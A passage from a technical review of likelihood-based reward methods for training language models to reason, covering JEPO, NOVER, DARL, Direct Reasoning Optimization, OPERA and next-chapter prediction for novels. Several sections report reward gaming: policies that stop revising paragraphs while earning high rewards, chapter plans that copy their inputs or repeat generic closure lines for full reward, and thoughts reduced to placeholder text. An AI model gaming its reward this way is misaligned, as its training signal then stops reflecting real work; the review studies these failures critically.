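JEPO's next test used Numina, a mathematics collection in which some answers are expressions or conditions. The algebra program couldn't verify at least 40% of the 22,000 training examples. Reinforcement learning with the program improved faster than JEPO when the same program graded the test. JEPO did slightly better than reinforcement learning with the program when a judge model also reviewed the answers the program had rejected, especially on the part of the test the program couldn't handle. A combined method, which used JEPO only when none of the rollouts passed the program's check, did well under both grading methods.

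JEPO raised the probability the model gave to the reference answers in the test set. Training with the algebra program did not, even though accuracy improved. The program accepts many forms of a correct answer, so the model can become more accurate without favouring the form used in the data. A low likelihood for the reference answer is therefore poor evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

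This matters for JEPO's experiment on proofs, where likelihood was the only measure. Tang and colleagues trained 8B and 70B Llama models on Numina problems whose reference answers are proofs of several sentences or paragraphs, using either JEPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same proofs. At both sizes, JEPO gave unseen proofs a higher likelihood after the same number of passes through the data, and it also reached a higher final likelihood. But each pass takes more computing with JEPO, because it generates several thoughts for each proof. Nobody graded any proofs written by the models, because even frontier models at the time were unreliable at assessing them.

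The experiment shows that thoughts can help a model predict proofs, but it doesn't show that the model writes more valid ones. With the reward for thoughts but no imitation part, the likelihood levelled off at a worse value. Tang and colleagues suggest that a thought about a proof is usually an outline, so the model still has to learn how to write the details. JEPO also worked poorly on proofs when they divided the log-probability by the answer's length. In the 300-token example, this would shrink the better thought's 357-fold advantage to about 2% before the averaging step.

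NOVER's experiments covered more kinds of writing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models on seven datasets, usually with 2,000 examples each, and compared NOVER with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. They removed questions from the three general reasoning datasets if the reference answer was only a number, a word or a single sentence. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the models' open-ended answers.

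| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | SFT | NOVER | Official instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven datasets | 31.1 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| Stories | 24.2 | 37.9 | 50.8 | 67.7 |
| Translation | 19.3 | 23.3 | 26.8 | 23.5 |

NOVER's lead over SFT is large and appears on all seven datasets, with both 3B and 7B models. On "social stories", which explain everyday situations to autistic children, the ordinary instruct model was far ahead of NOVER, so training with the reward gave only part of the benefit of general instruction training there.

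A variant of NOVER did better without reference stories. The policy wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the target was the written criteria for a good social story. Training thus rewarded stories that made the criteria more predictable. The score rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, and human readers preferred the new stories on all six criteria. For this task, the criteria were apparently a more useful target than a single reference story.

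SFT beat NOVER on a test in which some questions rest on a false premise, such as asking what a character thought of a conversation they missed. The 7B model scored 29.7% with SFT and 23.4% with NOVER. SFT trains the model directly on the correct refusals in the data, but NOVER can only reinforce answers the model already produces, and the model rarely refused.

NOVER's training was also fragile without its safeguards. Some runs ended in long, garbled thoughts, and others in thoughts that only named the subject of the question. The full method avoided both by updating the scoring model along with the policy, adding the efficiency reward, and giving no reward to badly formatted rollouts.

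### Rewarding answers close to the reference

All these rewards pull the policy towards the reference in some way. DARL tries to leave room for other wordings. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, start with RLPR's average token probability and compute it for the policy's own answer $y$ as well as for the reference. Let $\Delta = r(y^*) - r(y)$, or zero if that is negative. The reward is

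$$R = 0.99\, r(y^*) + 0.01\, \Delta \quad \text{if } \Delta \le r(y^*)/10$$

and only the first term if $\Delta$ is larger. Suppose the reference answer scores 0.80 after a thought and the policy's answer scores 0.75. The difference of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.08, so the policy earns a bonus of 0.0005. An answer that scores 0.70 is too far away and gets no bonus. The limit is wider when the model gives the reference a higher probability, on the theory that its other answers are then more likely to be correct.

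The reward is computed without comparing the meanings of the two answers. A wrong answer earns the bonus if it has the right average probability, and a correct answer doesn't earn it if the model gives that answer a higher probability than it gives the reference. The bonus is also tiny, so it could change which rollout gets the higher reward only when their reference scores are almost equal.

On Qwen2.5-7B, DARL raised the average of six reasoning benchmarks from RLPR's 50.0 to 51.3, with nearly all of the gain coming from AIME 2024. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, the average rose from 37.0 to 46.5, but the diversity bonus seems to explain only part of that gain. On three of those tests, RLPR averaged 52.8 in the main comparison, while Huang and colleagues' own training averaged 59.2 without the bonus and 62.6 with it. About two-thirds of the gain on these three tests therefore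 came from other differences between the runs.

The evidence for greater diversity is more direct. Huang and colleagues had another model reword the reference answers, and DARL gave these rewordings a higher probability than RLPR did. This shows more tolerance for different ways of saying the same thing, but a story or an essay needs more than that. On WritingBench, where a judge model grades the writing, DARL scored 70.9, RLPR 67.5, and the official instruct version of the same Qwen model 80.7.

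## Why reasoning can disappear when answers are long

A likelihood reward can rise because the policy's thoughts get better, or because the policy gets better at imitating the reference answer whether or not it thinks first. The thoughts improve when answers are short, but several experiments with long answers found that the reward rose entirely through better imitation, while the thoughts shrank to almost nothing.

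### Short answers, where thoughts help

The most direct evidence comes from *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 comparison from Meta. The researchers trained two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Two of their datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, have short mathematical answers. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions and responses) and about 50,000 proofs from Numina, have mostly long answers.

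They compared the likelihood rewards with exact-match reinforcement learning and with SFT, which trained the model to write the reference answer right after the question, with no reasoning in between. The table gives accuracy on short answers when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
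| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| SFT, no thought | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Sequence probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 | 56.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 |

With 32 thoughts per question, the likelihood rewards beat exact match in 14 of the 16 comparisons, usually by a point or two. With four thoughts, the ranking was mixed, and JEPO, which the researchers ran only in this setting, did about as well as plain log-probability. Thoughts seem to matter here, since SFT without them left both models slightly worse than before training.

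Log-probability training has one weakness on these tasks, which is lower accuracy when answers are sampled at random. When Qwen sampled its MATH answers according to their probabilities, accuracy was 44.2% after log-probability training and 55.4% after exact-match training. But the log-probability model gave the correct answers a lower perplexity, 1.55 compared with 1.99 for SFT and 8.25 for exact match. Both results are probably because the log score penalizes confident mistakes. The policy therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

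### Long answers, where thoughts vanish

For long answers, the researchers measured only how well each model predicted the reference. The table gives perplexity, with the average thought length in brackets. The length includes formatting tokens, so an empty thought counts as 5 tokens.

| Training | Qwen, proofs | Llama, proofs | Qwen, Alpaca | Llama, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 (225.6) | 3.62 (474.0) | 4.04 (83.7) | 3.85 (134.2) |
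| SFT, no thought | 2.77 (5.0) | 3.04 (5.0) | 2.44 (5.0) | 2.56 (5.0) |
| Log-probability | 2.77 (5.3) | 3.04 (9.1) | 2.44 (16.7) | 2.56 (14.2) |
| JEPO | 2.78 (14.1) | 3.04 (34.1) | 2.45 (16.6) | 2.57 (14.8) |
| Average token probability | 2.78 (10.0) | 3.05 (9.1) | 2.46 (15.2) | 2.59 (9.1) |
| Sequence probability | 3.27 (225.2) | 3.62 (469.6) | 3.66 (16.6) | 4.84 (58.6) |

Log-probability training matched SFT to two decimal places on all four combinations by nearly eliminating the thought. By the end of training, it was effectively SFT that used more compute. Sequence probability preserved the thoughts on proofs only because its rewards were too close to zero for the policy to learn from them.

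Another measurement confirms that the remaining thoughts had no effect on the prediction. If thoughts differ in how much they help, averaging the answer's probability over many of them improves the prediction. On MATH, averaging over 32 thoughts raised Qwen's log-probability per token from −0.44 to −0.39. On proofs, the log-probability was the same to four decimal places with or without averaging.

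### Explanations and failed remedies

Under log-probability rewards, thoughts also shrank at first on the short-answer tasks, but later grew longer again. An explanation therefore has to account for both the initial drop and the lack of recovery when answers are long.

The drop in thought length is easier to explain, because longer thoughts tended to make the reference answer less probable. The researchers found this by sampling 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 questions and comparing thoughts for the same question. When they pooled all the proof questions, the correlation almost disappeared and turned slightly positive. But the training algorithm compares thoughts only with others for the same question, so the correlation within each question is the one that matters. The starting models had probably had little practice at answering after a thought, and they gave the reference answer a higher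 probability directly after the question than after one. However, the same correlation existed on MATH, where thoughts recovered their length, so it doesn't by itself explain why thoughts stay short when answers are long.

The failure to recover might be a credit assignment problem. A thought gets one reward for all its tokens, and the more tokens it has, the harder it is to tell which ones helped. Long thoughts would then need more training to become useful, and short ones would do better early on. If so, forcing the policy to keep writing long thoughts should eventually help.

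Two changes to training kept the thoughts longer. One was a penalty for every token below a minimum length of between 100 and 500 tokens, set to roughly cancel what the policy gained by shortening its thoughts. The other was a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model. With either change, the reference answers ended up less probable than when the thoughts were allowed to vanish. Credit assignment also doesn't explain why thoughts never shrank under the sequence probability reward on the mathematics problems.

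A third explanation is that the model does its thinking while it writes the answer. Each new token takes another pass through the network, so a model writing several hundred tokens can do a lot of computation outside its thought, but one writing two or three tokens can do almost none. A written proof also includes much of its own reasoning, which a thought would only repeat. If this explanation is right, thoughts should become gradually less useful as answers get longer. The researchers suggest testing this on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

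Another possible explanation was that the model was not used to writing proofs after a thought. To address this, Llama was first trained on reference proofs placed after its own thoughts, with updates only on the proof tokens. Thoughts then shrank less during reinforcement learning, settling at around 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched SFT. This is the most informative of the failures because perplexity did not improve on SFT even when the model kept its thoughts.

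### The case for longer training

JEPO beat SFT at predicting proofs in the original experiments by Tang and colleagues. The Meta researchers point out that those runs lasted about ten times longer, with larger batches (64 or 128 problems per update instead of 8) and a lower learning rate (by a factor of 25). Tang and colleagues also used larger models. Their result fits the credit-assignment explanation, in which long thoughts become useful only after a lot of training.

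But JEPO's lead could instead come from more varied training. Tang and colleagues observe that the policy learns each reference answer after a changing set of thoughts, which adds variety. This could reduce memorization and improve predictions of new proofs even if the thoughts contained nothing useful. They also don't report how long the thoughts were by the end of training.

A simple test would be to replace the trained model's thought with one written for a different problem. If the proof became much less probable, the original thought must have contained something specific to its own problem. Running SFT on proofs placed after unrelated thoughts, with the same compute as JEPO, would show how much variety alone helps.

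Extending the Meta runs tenfold would help separate the other explanations. Thoughts should eventually get longer again and start to lower perplexity if credit assignment is the problem, but stay short throughout if the model thinks while writing the answer. Answer length alone can't fully explain why reasoning disappears, since policies that plan the next chapter of a novel keep writing their plans.

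### How style drowns out reasoning

In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) identify another problem with long answers, which they call dilution. Most tokens in a long reference answer have about the same probability whatever reasoning the policy generated beforehand. The researchers inspected tens of examples by hand and estimated that only 2% to 3% of tokens depended noticeably on the reasoning, and often less than 1% in legal contracts.

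In one example, the policy had to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper after reading reviewers' comments. In one thought, it correctly worked out that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, and in another it gave up. The human-written revision had a higher total log-probability after the second thought, mainly because the first made one token, the number "2", less likely.

They also derive how quickly the signal fades. Suppose a good thought raises the probability of one decisive token by $\delta$, and the probabilities of the other tokens vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$. In an average over $t$ tokens, the gain from the good thought, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is about

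$$z \approx \frac{\delta/t}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, this ratio is 2 for a 25-token answer and 0.5 for a 400-token answer. If the random variations have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the ratio for 400 tokens drops to 0.08.

The derivation is pessimistic because it assumes that a longer answer still has only one decisive token. If 2% of the 400 tokens were decisive and a good thought raised all eight by the same amount, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 4 with independent noise, and dilution would not be a problem. With correlated noise, the ratio would be only about 0.6. The main danger is therefore noise that affects many tokens at once, such as when a thought shifts the model's style slightly away from the reference's.

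This kind of shared noise may also help explain the Meta results. In the earlier 300-token example, the better thought increased the log-probability by 5.9. If dropping the thought made every token 2% more probable, the log-probability would rise by about the same amount. Training would then reward dropping the thought about as much as improving it.

### Weighting the tokens that depend on the thought

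Direct Reasoning Optimization tries to find the decisive tokens by comparing rollouts. For each reference token $j$, the trainer calculates the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its probability across 16 thoughts, and gives more weight to tokens that vary more:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}} \cdot \text{clip}(p_{ij})$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ after thought $i$. Clipping sets probabilities below about 0.05 or above about 0.85 to the nearest limit, which removes much of the noise from tokens that are nearly impossible or nearly certain. The setting $\omega$ was between 1 and 2.

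The weighting has only a modest effect. The standard deviation of a probability is at most about 0.5, so with $\omega = 2$ a decisive token gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of a token whose probability never varies. If 2% of the tokens are decisive, their share of the total weight rises to at most about 5%. High variance also shows only that a token's probability changes with the thought, and the change could come from the thought's style.

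As a further safeguard, the method has a frozen copy of the starting model write up to ten yes-or-no criteria for each question, based on the reference answer. Training skips a group of rollouts if no answer in it meets one of the criteria, or if any of the top quarter by reward meets fewer than 60% of them. The criteria add nothing to the reward. The method also filters out questions on which the token probabilities hardly vary between thoughts. This removed more than 80% of the questions on three of the four datasets.

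The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained Qwen3-14B model to the original on paragraph revision and medical questions. The references averaged 258 tokens for paragraph revision and 116 for medical questions.

| Training | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 |
| Average token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 |
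| Weighted tokens | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Weighted tokens and criteria | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| Full method | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Clipping by itself raised the revision score from 54.3 to 55.1, so the weights provided most of the gain from the new formula. The weights also sped up learning, with the weighted reward reaching in 96 steps the level that the plain average reached in 288. The criteria helped even more on this task, because without them the policy sometimes stopped revising paragraphs while still earning high rewards. Adding the criteria to the reward as a score, instead of using them to reject groups, gave only 54.6 and didn't prevent this.

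The revision results need some caution because the judge saw the human revision and chose the candidate that best reflected its changes. A high score therefore partly measures closeness to the human revision, which the training also rewarded. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the trained model improved only from 48.7 to 49.3, and a smaller 4B version from 42.8 to 44.9.

Unlike in the Meta experiments, the reasoning did not disappear. The combined length of thought and answer rose from about 900 tokens to 1,900 on paragraph revision and from 800 to 1,200 on medical questions. The weighting can't be the reason, since outputs grew almost as much with the plain average. More likely reasons are that Qwen3-14B could already reason at length and that the reward had no imitation term, so the policy could not improve simply by learning to copy the reference.

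### Rewarding useful reflection

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, June 2026) rewards individual steps within the thought. The paper first tested whether thoughts affect creative writing at all, by replacing Qwen3-8B's thoughts with ones from three stronger models and letting Qwen3-8B write the final response. Its score on a creative writing benchmark rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8. This is fairly direct evidence that a thought can improve a long answer, although the stronger models' thoughts may also have contained phrases or passages that Qwen3-8B could copy.

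The method divides each thought into steps and measures the log-probability of the reference response after each one. A step counts as productive if it contains a reflection phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and raises that log-probability. With $n$ productive steps, the reward is $\tanh(n/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant, so each productive step adds less than the one before.

The first reward depends only on the direction of each change in log-probability. Suppose the log-probability starts at −210, rises to −207, falls back to −210 and rises to −207 again. The thought gets credit for two productive steps, although the second only reversed the drop before it. A second reward partly corrects for this. It ranks the rollouts in a group by the log-probability of the reference after the whole output, including the policy's own response.

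Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 20,000 examples written by Qwen3-32B, which contained many reflective passages. The table shows how much each stage contributed to scores on four writing tests, all graded by language models.

| Model | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
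| Qwen3-8B | 35.8 | 37.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| After SFT | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| After OPERA | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 | −26.1 | 37.8 | 49.6 |
| After SFT | 29.7 | 37.5 | 63.2 | 71.3 |
| After OPERA | 30.1 | 49.8 | 67.1 | 72.1 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement, especially for Llama. The only large gain from reinforcement learning appears on HelloBench generation, where the researchers rescaled the scores, which quadrupled the differences. On the original scale, Qwen gained about 2 points out of 100 and Llama about 3.

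The reflection reward seems responsible for Qwen's gain on that test. Without it, the score was 41.6, no better than after SFT. On the other three tests, removing it lowered scores by at most 1.6 points. Rewarding reflection without the ranking was worse, lowering the Creative Writing score to 68.6, below the SFT model's. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as superficial overthinking.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the thought

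Even if thoughts survive training, the model may not use them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues showed in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026) that this can happen with short, checkable answers too. They measured two properties of a thought.

The first is its causal importance. The researchers cut the thought off after each token in turn and made the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after the full thought. The score is the average difference between them:

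$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.9 at the end of the thought. If it was 0.9 throughout, the score is 0, because the thought changed nothing. If it was 0.1 for the first half of the thought and then jumped to 0.9, the score is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

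The second property is sufficiency. After deleting the answer from the thought, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer, once with the question and once without it. The thought is sufficient if both attempts agree. The test is lenient because a thought can pass with steps missing.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with ordinary rewards for correct answers on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithms. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, a Llama model's entire reasoning on one puzzle became "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the prompt.

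The researchers then trained the same model to answer without thinking. Compared with training with thoughts, this was about 5 points more accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on tasks where at least one measure was high. The two measures were therefore fairly good indicators of where the thoughts were useful.

Two remedies worked. On eight tasks with scores near zero, SFT on 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised final causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both measures, without requiring worked examples or reducing accuracy.

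On the hardest MATH problems, rewarding correct answers alone raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model could not learn these problems without better intermediate reasoning. The Meta results fit this pattern. Thoughts recovered on mathematics problems that the models could rarely solve without them, and disappeared on proofs that the models could predict just as well without thinking.

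## Predicting the next chapter of a novel

A published novel is a hard test for a likelihood reward because the earlier chapters don't determine the next one the way a calculation determines its answer. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trained a policy to plan the next chapter of a book and rewarded it when the plan made the real chapter more probable. People who work in creative writing then compared chapters written with and without these plans. This comparison is the most direct test of whether a prediction reward improves creative writing.

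The policy still reasoned after training, whereas in the experiments on proofs its reasoning disappeared. Its outputs averaged 777 words before training and 796 afterwards. Here, a separate model with fixed weights makes the predictions, so the policy can increase its reward only by improving its plan, not by learning to imitate the text.

### What the policy sees and writes

The policy receives five kinds of information about the book:

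| Input | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Sketch of the whole story | 787 |
| Summary of the chapters so far | 676 |
| Character sheets for the three main characters | 2,073 |
| Full text of the previous chapter | 2,466 |
| Synopsis of the next chapter | 154 |

The synopsis summarizes the real next chapter and averages 7.4% of its length. It comes from SuperSummary, a website of study guides. A language model condensed the site's other chapter summaries into the story sketch and the summary of the story so far. The sketch covers the whole book, so it also gives the policy some information about what happens after the chapter it is planning.

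One example comes from Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*. The synopsis says that Peter tells Carl his son is missing. In the real chapter, Carl expects a member of staff on the phone but hears Peter's voice, and reflects that they have hardly ever spoken. The synopsis therefore gives the policy the event, and the policy has to work out how the scene might unfold.

The policy reasons about the story information, citing the inputs it uses, and ends with a paragraph giving a detailed plan for the next chapter. The plan then goes to the story generator, a frozen copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that the policy started from. During training, the generator only calculates the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. For the human comparison, it writes a new chapter from the same story information and the plan.

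### From perplexity to reward

Gurung and Lapata call their reward VR-CLI, for Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. With $x$ for the story information, $a$ for the plan and $y$ for the real chapter, the percentage improvement in perplexity is

$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

and the reward depends on which of four bands it falls into:

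$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } I < 0.05 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.05 \le I < 1 \\ 0.9 & \text{if } 1 \le I < 2 \\ 1 & \text{if } I \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

If a plan lowers the perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8, the improvement is 1.67% and the reward is 0.9. This small improvement is an average over every token, so it adds up over a chapter. Over 2,500 tokens, the information gain is about 42 nats, which makes the whole chapter roughly 10¹⁸ times more probable.

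The low first threshold matters early in training, when good plans are rare. Before training, the 7B policy's plans on average made the real chapter slightly harder to predict (an improvement of −0.06%). Plans that make the prediction worse all get zero reward, so training doesn't reinforce the least harmful of a bad set, which can happen with RLP. The bands also make the reward less precise. Improvements of 1.1% and 1.9% get the same reward, while 0.9% and 1.1% get very different ones.

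Gurung and Lapata chose 30 novels published in 2024 or later, partly so that the models would not have seen them. They used 22 for training, four for validation and four for testing. After they removed very short and very long chapters and the first and last two of each book, 1,004 chapters remained for training and 181 for testing.

### Which chapters people preferred

For the human comparison, the researchers picked five chapters from each test book. They collected one judgement per chapter for each pair of methods, or 20 judgements per pair. Readers saw the story information and two candidate chapters, and spent about half an hour comparing the two. The table shows how often they preferred the chapter written with a trained plan, excluding ties.

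| Quality judged | Against no plan (%) | Against an untrained plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| Development | 52.9 | 66.7 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 |
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 |

Readers judged chapters written from trained plans more creative and better written than chapters written without a plan, but no better in plot, characters or development. The language result is odd because the same frozen model wrote the prose in both cases, and it may be partly noise. When three readers each judged 20 pairs of chapters, one written without a plan and one with an untrained plan, they barely agreed on language (kappa of 0.06) and agreed only a little on overall quality (0.21).

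The paper describes the trained model as "overwhelmingly preferred", which is too strong for samples of this size. The overall figure of 76.5% comes from 13 wins, 4 losses and 3 ties. If the readers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20. The 64.7% against untrained plans comes from 11 wins and 6 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. Untrained plans had beaten no plan by 12 to 6. So there is reasonable evidence that trained plans are better than no plan, but only weak evidence that the training made the plans better.

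With a 3-billion-parameter model as both policy and generator, the trained plans beat writing without a plan by only 9 to 8. They beat untrained plans by 10 to 6 overall but lost to them on creativity and language. Training hardly improved the smaller policy at the prediction task it was rewarded for. On the test books, its plans improved perplexity by 0.09% for science fiction and made it slightly worse for fantasy, romance and historical fiction. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the method, because it can't show whether the reward leads to better writing.

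The larger policy improved its predictions in all four genres:

| Genre | Untrained plans (%) | Trained plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Fantasy | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Romance | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Historical | −0.33 | 0.60 |

According to the paper's abstract, the readers' preference for the trained plans was also stronger in science fiction and fantasy. The science fiction claim is based on only five judgements comparing the trained plans with no plan. The trained plans won all five, but the judgements apparently came from a single novel. In fantasy, the trained plans won four times and lost four times.

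Gurung and Lapata also tried SFT, training the generator on the 1,004 real chapters. Its output became highly repetitive, with only 24% of the words in an average chapter distinct, compared with 33% for the original model. Even after the obvious loops were cut, readers preferred the chapters written from the trained plans in 18 of 20 comparisons. Gurung and Lapata suspect overfitting and expect that a much larger dataset would help, so this result mostly shows that 22 novels are too few for SFT to work well.

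In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to the generated ones, and the researchers stopped including it in the comparisons.

### Whether the reward tracks quality

VR-CLI depends on the assumption that a plan which makes the real chapter more probable will also help the generator write a better one. To test this, Gurung and Lapata compared each plan's perplexity improvement with how readers judged the chapter it produced. The rank correlation was 0.33 over 60 judgements (p = 0.01).

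This is modest support, since a correlation of 0.33 means that the reward accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the rankings. The 60 judgements also cover only 20 different chapters, each used in three comparisons, so they are not fully independent and the p-value is probably too low.

The plans printed in the paper are less encouraging. Several are for a chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, in which girls at a home for unmarried mothers cast a spell that transfers one girl's constant vomiting to their doctor. The untrained 7B policy's plan describes these events in order and includes each girl's attitude to the spell. It improves perplexity by 1.50%, for a reward of 0.9. After training, the policy's plan mentions the spell, jumps decades ahead to the end of the novel, and then repeatedly says that the chapter ends with a sense of closure. It improves perplexity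 by 2.58% and receives the full reward of 1. A plan from the trained 3B policy covers the chapter's events sensibly, but it worsens perplexity by 0.06% and receives a reward of 0.

A few examples can't show how common this is, but another measurement suggests that the policy learned to repeat its inputs. Before training, about 39% of the three-word sequences in the 7B policy's output already appeared in the story information. After training, about 70% did. The generator already has the story information, so copying it adds no new information, although it might help by picking out the relevant parts and placing them next to the chapter. The researchers did not check whether a passage of the same length copied directly from the inputs would have received as high a reward.

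### How much of this is filling in an outline

The synopsis supplies the chapter's main events, and the policy is rewarded only for what its plan adds to them. It never has to decide what should happen next, which is a large part of writing a novel. The human ratings fit this, because chapters written with and without a plan used the same synopsis, and readers rated them about equally on plot.

The synopsis also makes the reward usable by removing most cases where a good plan would get no reward just because the author wrote a different scene. The model still has to predict how the author handled the events in the synopsis, including whose reactions the chapter dwells on and which earlier details come back.

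The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn to expand a short outline into a more useful one. People who draft fiction with these models would value that skill, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model can invent a plot. Repeating the training without the synopsis would show whether the policy can learn anything about what should happen, and repeating it without the story sketch would show whether the policy relies on knowing the ending.

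Training never changes the generator's weights, so a better plan can alter what a chapter includes but not how well the generator writes a sentence. This may be one reason the real chapters won so easily.

### The follow-up on latent reasoning

The same group returned to the task in December 2025. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report that the original reward often led the policy to write generic advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting, instead of specific plans. Their remedy is to subtract half of the improvement that the same plan brings to a randomly chosen chapter $c$ from another book:

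$$R = I(y) - 0.5\, I(c)$$

Suppose a piece of generic advice lowers the perplexity of both the real chapter and the unrelated one by 1%. Its reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A specific plan that lowers the real chapter's perplexity by 0.8% and raises the unrelated chapter's by 0.2% earns 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The original measure would have ranked the generic advice higher.

The change made the vocabulary of the final plans about three times as varied. For a chapter of *The God of the Woods* in which the police hold a woman named Louise, the old reward produced a plan saying that the chapter is important and leaves the reader eager for more. The new reward produced a plan in which an officer tells Louise that John Paul has accused her, and she answers with sarcasm while worrying about her brother. This plan is much more useful to a writer, but the accusation comes directly from the synopsis. The new reward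 term doesn't discourage such copying, because a synopsis is specific to its own chapter.

The paper mainly presents LiteReason, a method for reasoning with less computation. It uses latent reasoning, in which a model does some of its reasoning in internal vectors that it never turns into words. LiteReason adds a small network that produces a few of these vectors in place of a written sentence, and the policy determines when to use it.

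| 7B policy | Improvement with the new reward (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.067 | 832 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.666 | 721 |
| LiteReason | 0.478 | 193 |

LiteReason kept 69% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning while using about a quarter of the tokens, and it generated half as many tokens during training. In a new human comparison, again with 20 judgements per pair of methods, chapters from ordinary reinforcement learning ranked highest and LiteReason's came second. The untrained model and two other latent methods were well behind.

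This is the closest thing to a replication of the original result, and readers again preferred plans from trained models to plans from untrained ones. But it comes from the same laboratory and uses the same 30 books and a modified reward. The same result from an independent group working with other novels would be much stronger evidence.

### Other kinds of writing

Scoring a plan by how well it predicts the real text has spread to technical writing, though so far only as a test, not for training. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, had models forecast how recent physics and mathematics papers continue, then used a separate model to measure how much each forecast raised the probability of the real continuation. Unlike the experiments on novels, this one included a control for copying, in which the scoring model received extra text from earlier in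 the paper instead of a forecast.

On 1,363 unfinished equations, forecasts from every model tested beat this control, and forecasts from stronger models helped more. Ranard also tested them on 661 longer passages that mixed prose and formulas. The forecasts still helped, but the results were noisier. Giving the best model more time to reason also made a less consistent difference.

The benefit was also largest near the start of each passage and faded as the scored text got longer. Something similar probably happens with novels, because the generator predicts each word of the real chapter with all of the author's earlier sentences in view. After a few pages, those sentences show who is present and what they are arguing about, so the plan helps less. When the generator writes its own chapter, it doesn't have the author's sentences to follow and needs the plan throughout. A reward based on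 the real text may therefore undervalue plans that would keep a long chapter on course.

In dialogue, the text to predict is the next thing a person says. Ranard describes experiments in which Gandhi and colleagues rewarded a model for assigning a high likelihood to the real next turn. When they used a judge model's scores as the reward instead, the scores rose while the real reply became less probable.

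Other recent work on fiction rewards the prose itself instead of using likelihood as the reward. *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories, using scores from a judge model along with human-written references. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers at Meta hid the continuations of published stories, as in next-chapter prediction, but used them to develop rubrics that score the original text above a model's. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write continuations that score well on those rubrics.

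In a blind comparison, the Meta researchers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's by 19 to 1. They were judging their own method, so the margin is hard to compare with the 13 to 4 that Gurung and Lapata got from recruited readers. But they noticed that the original model used clichéd similes and didn't match the author's style, and a better chapter plan would probably not have fixed those faults.

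## Comparing the finished response with a reference text

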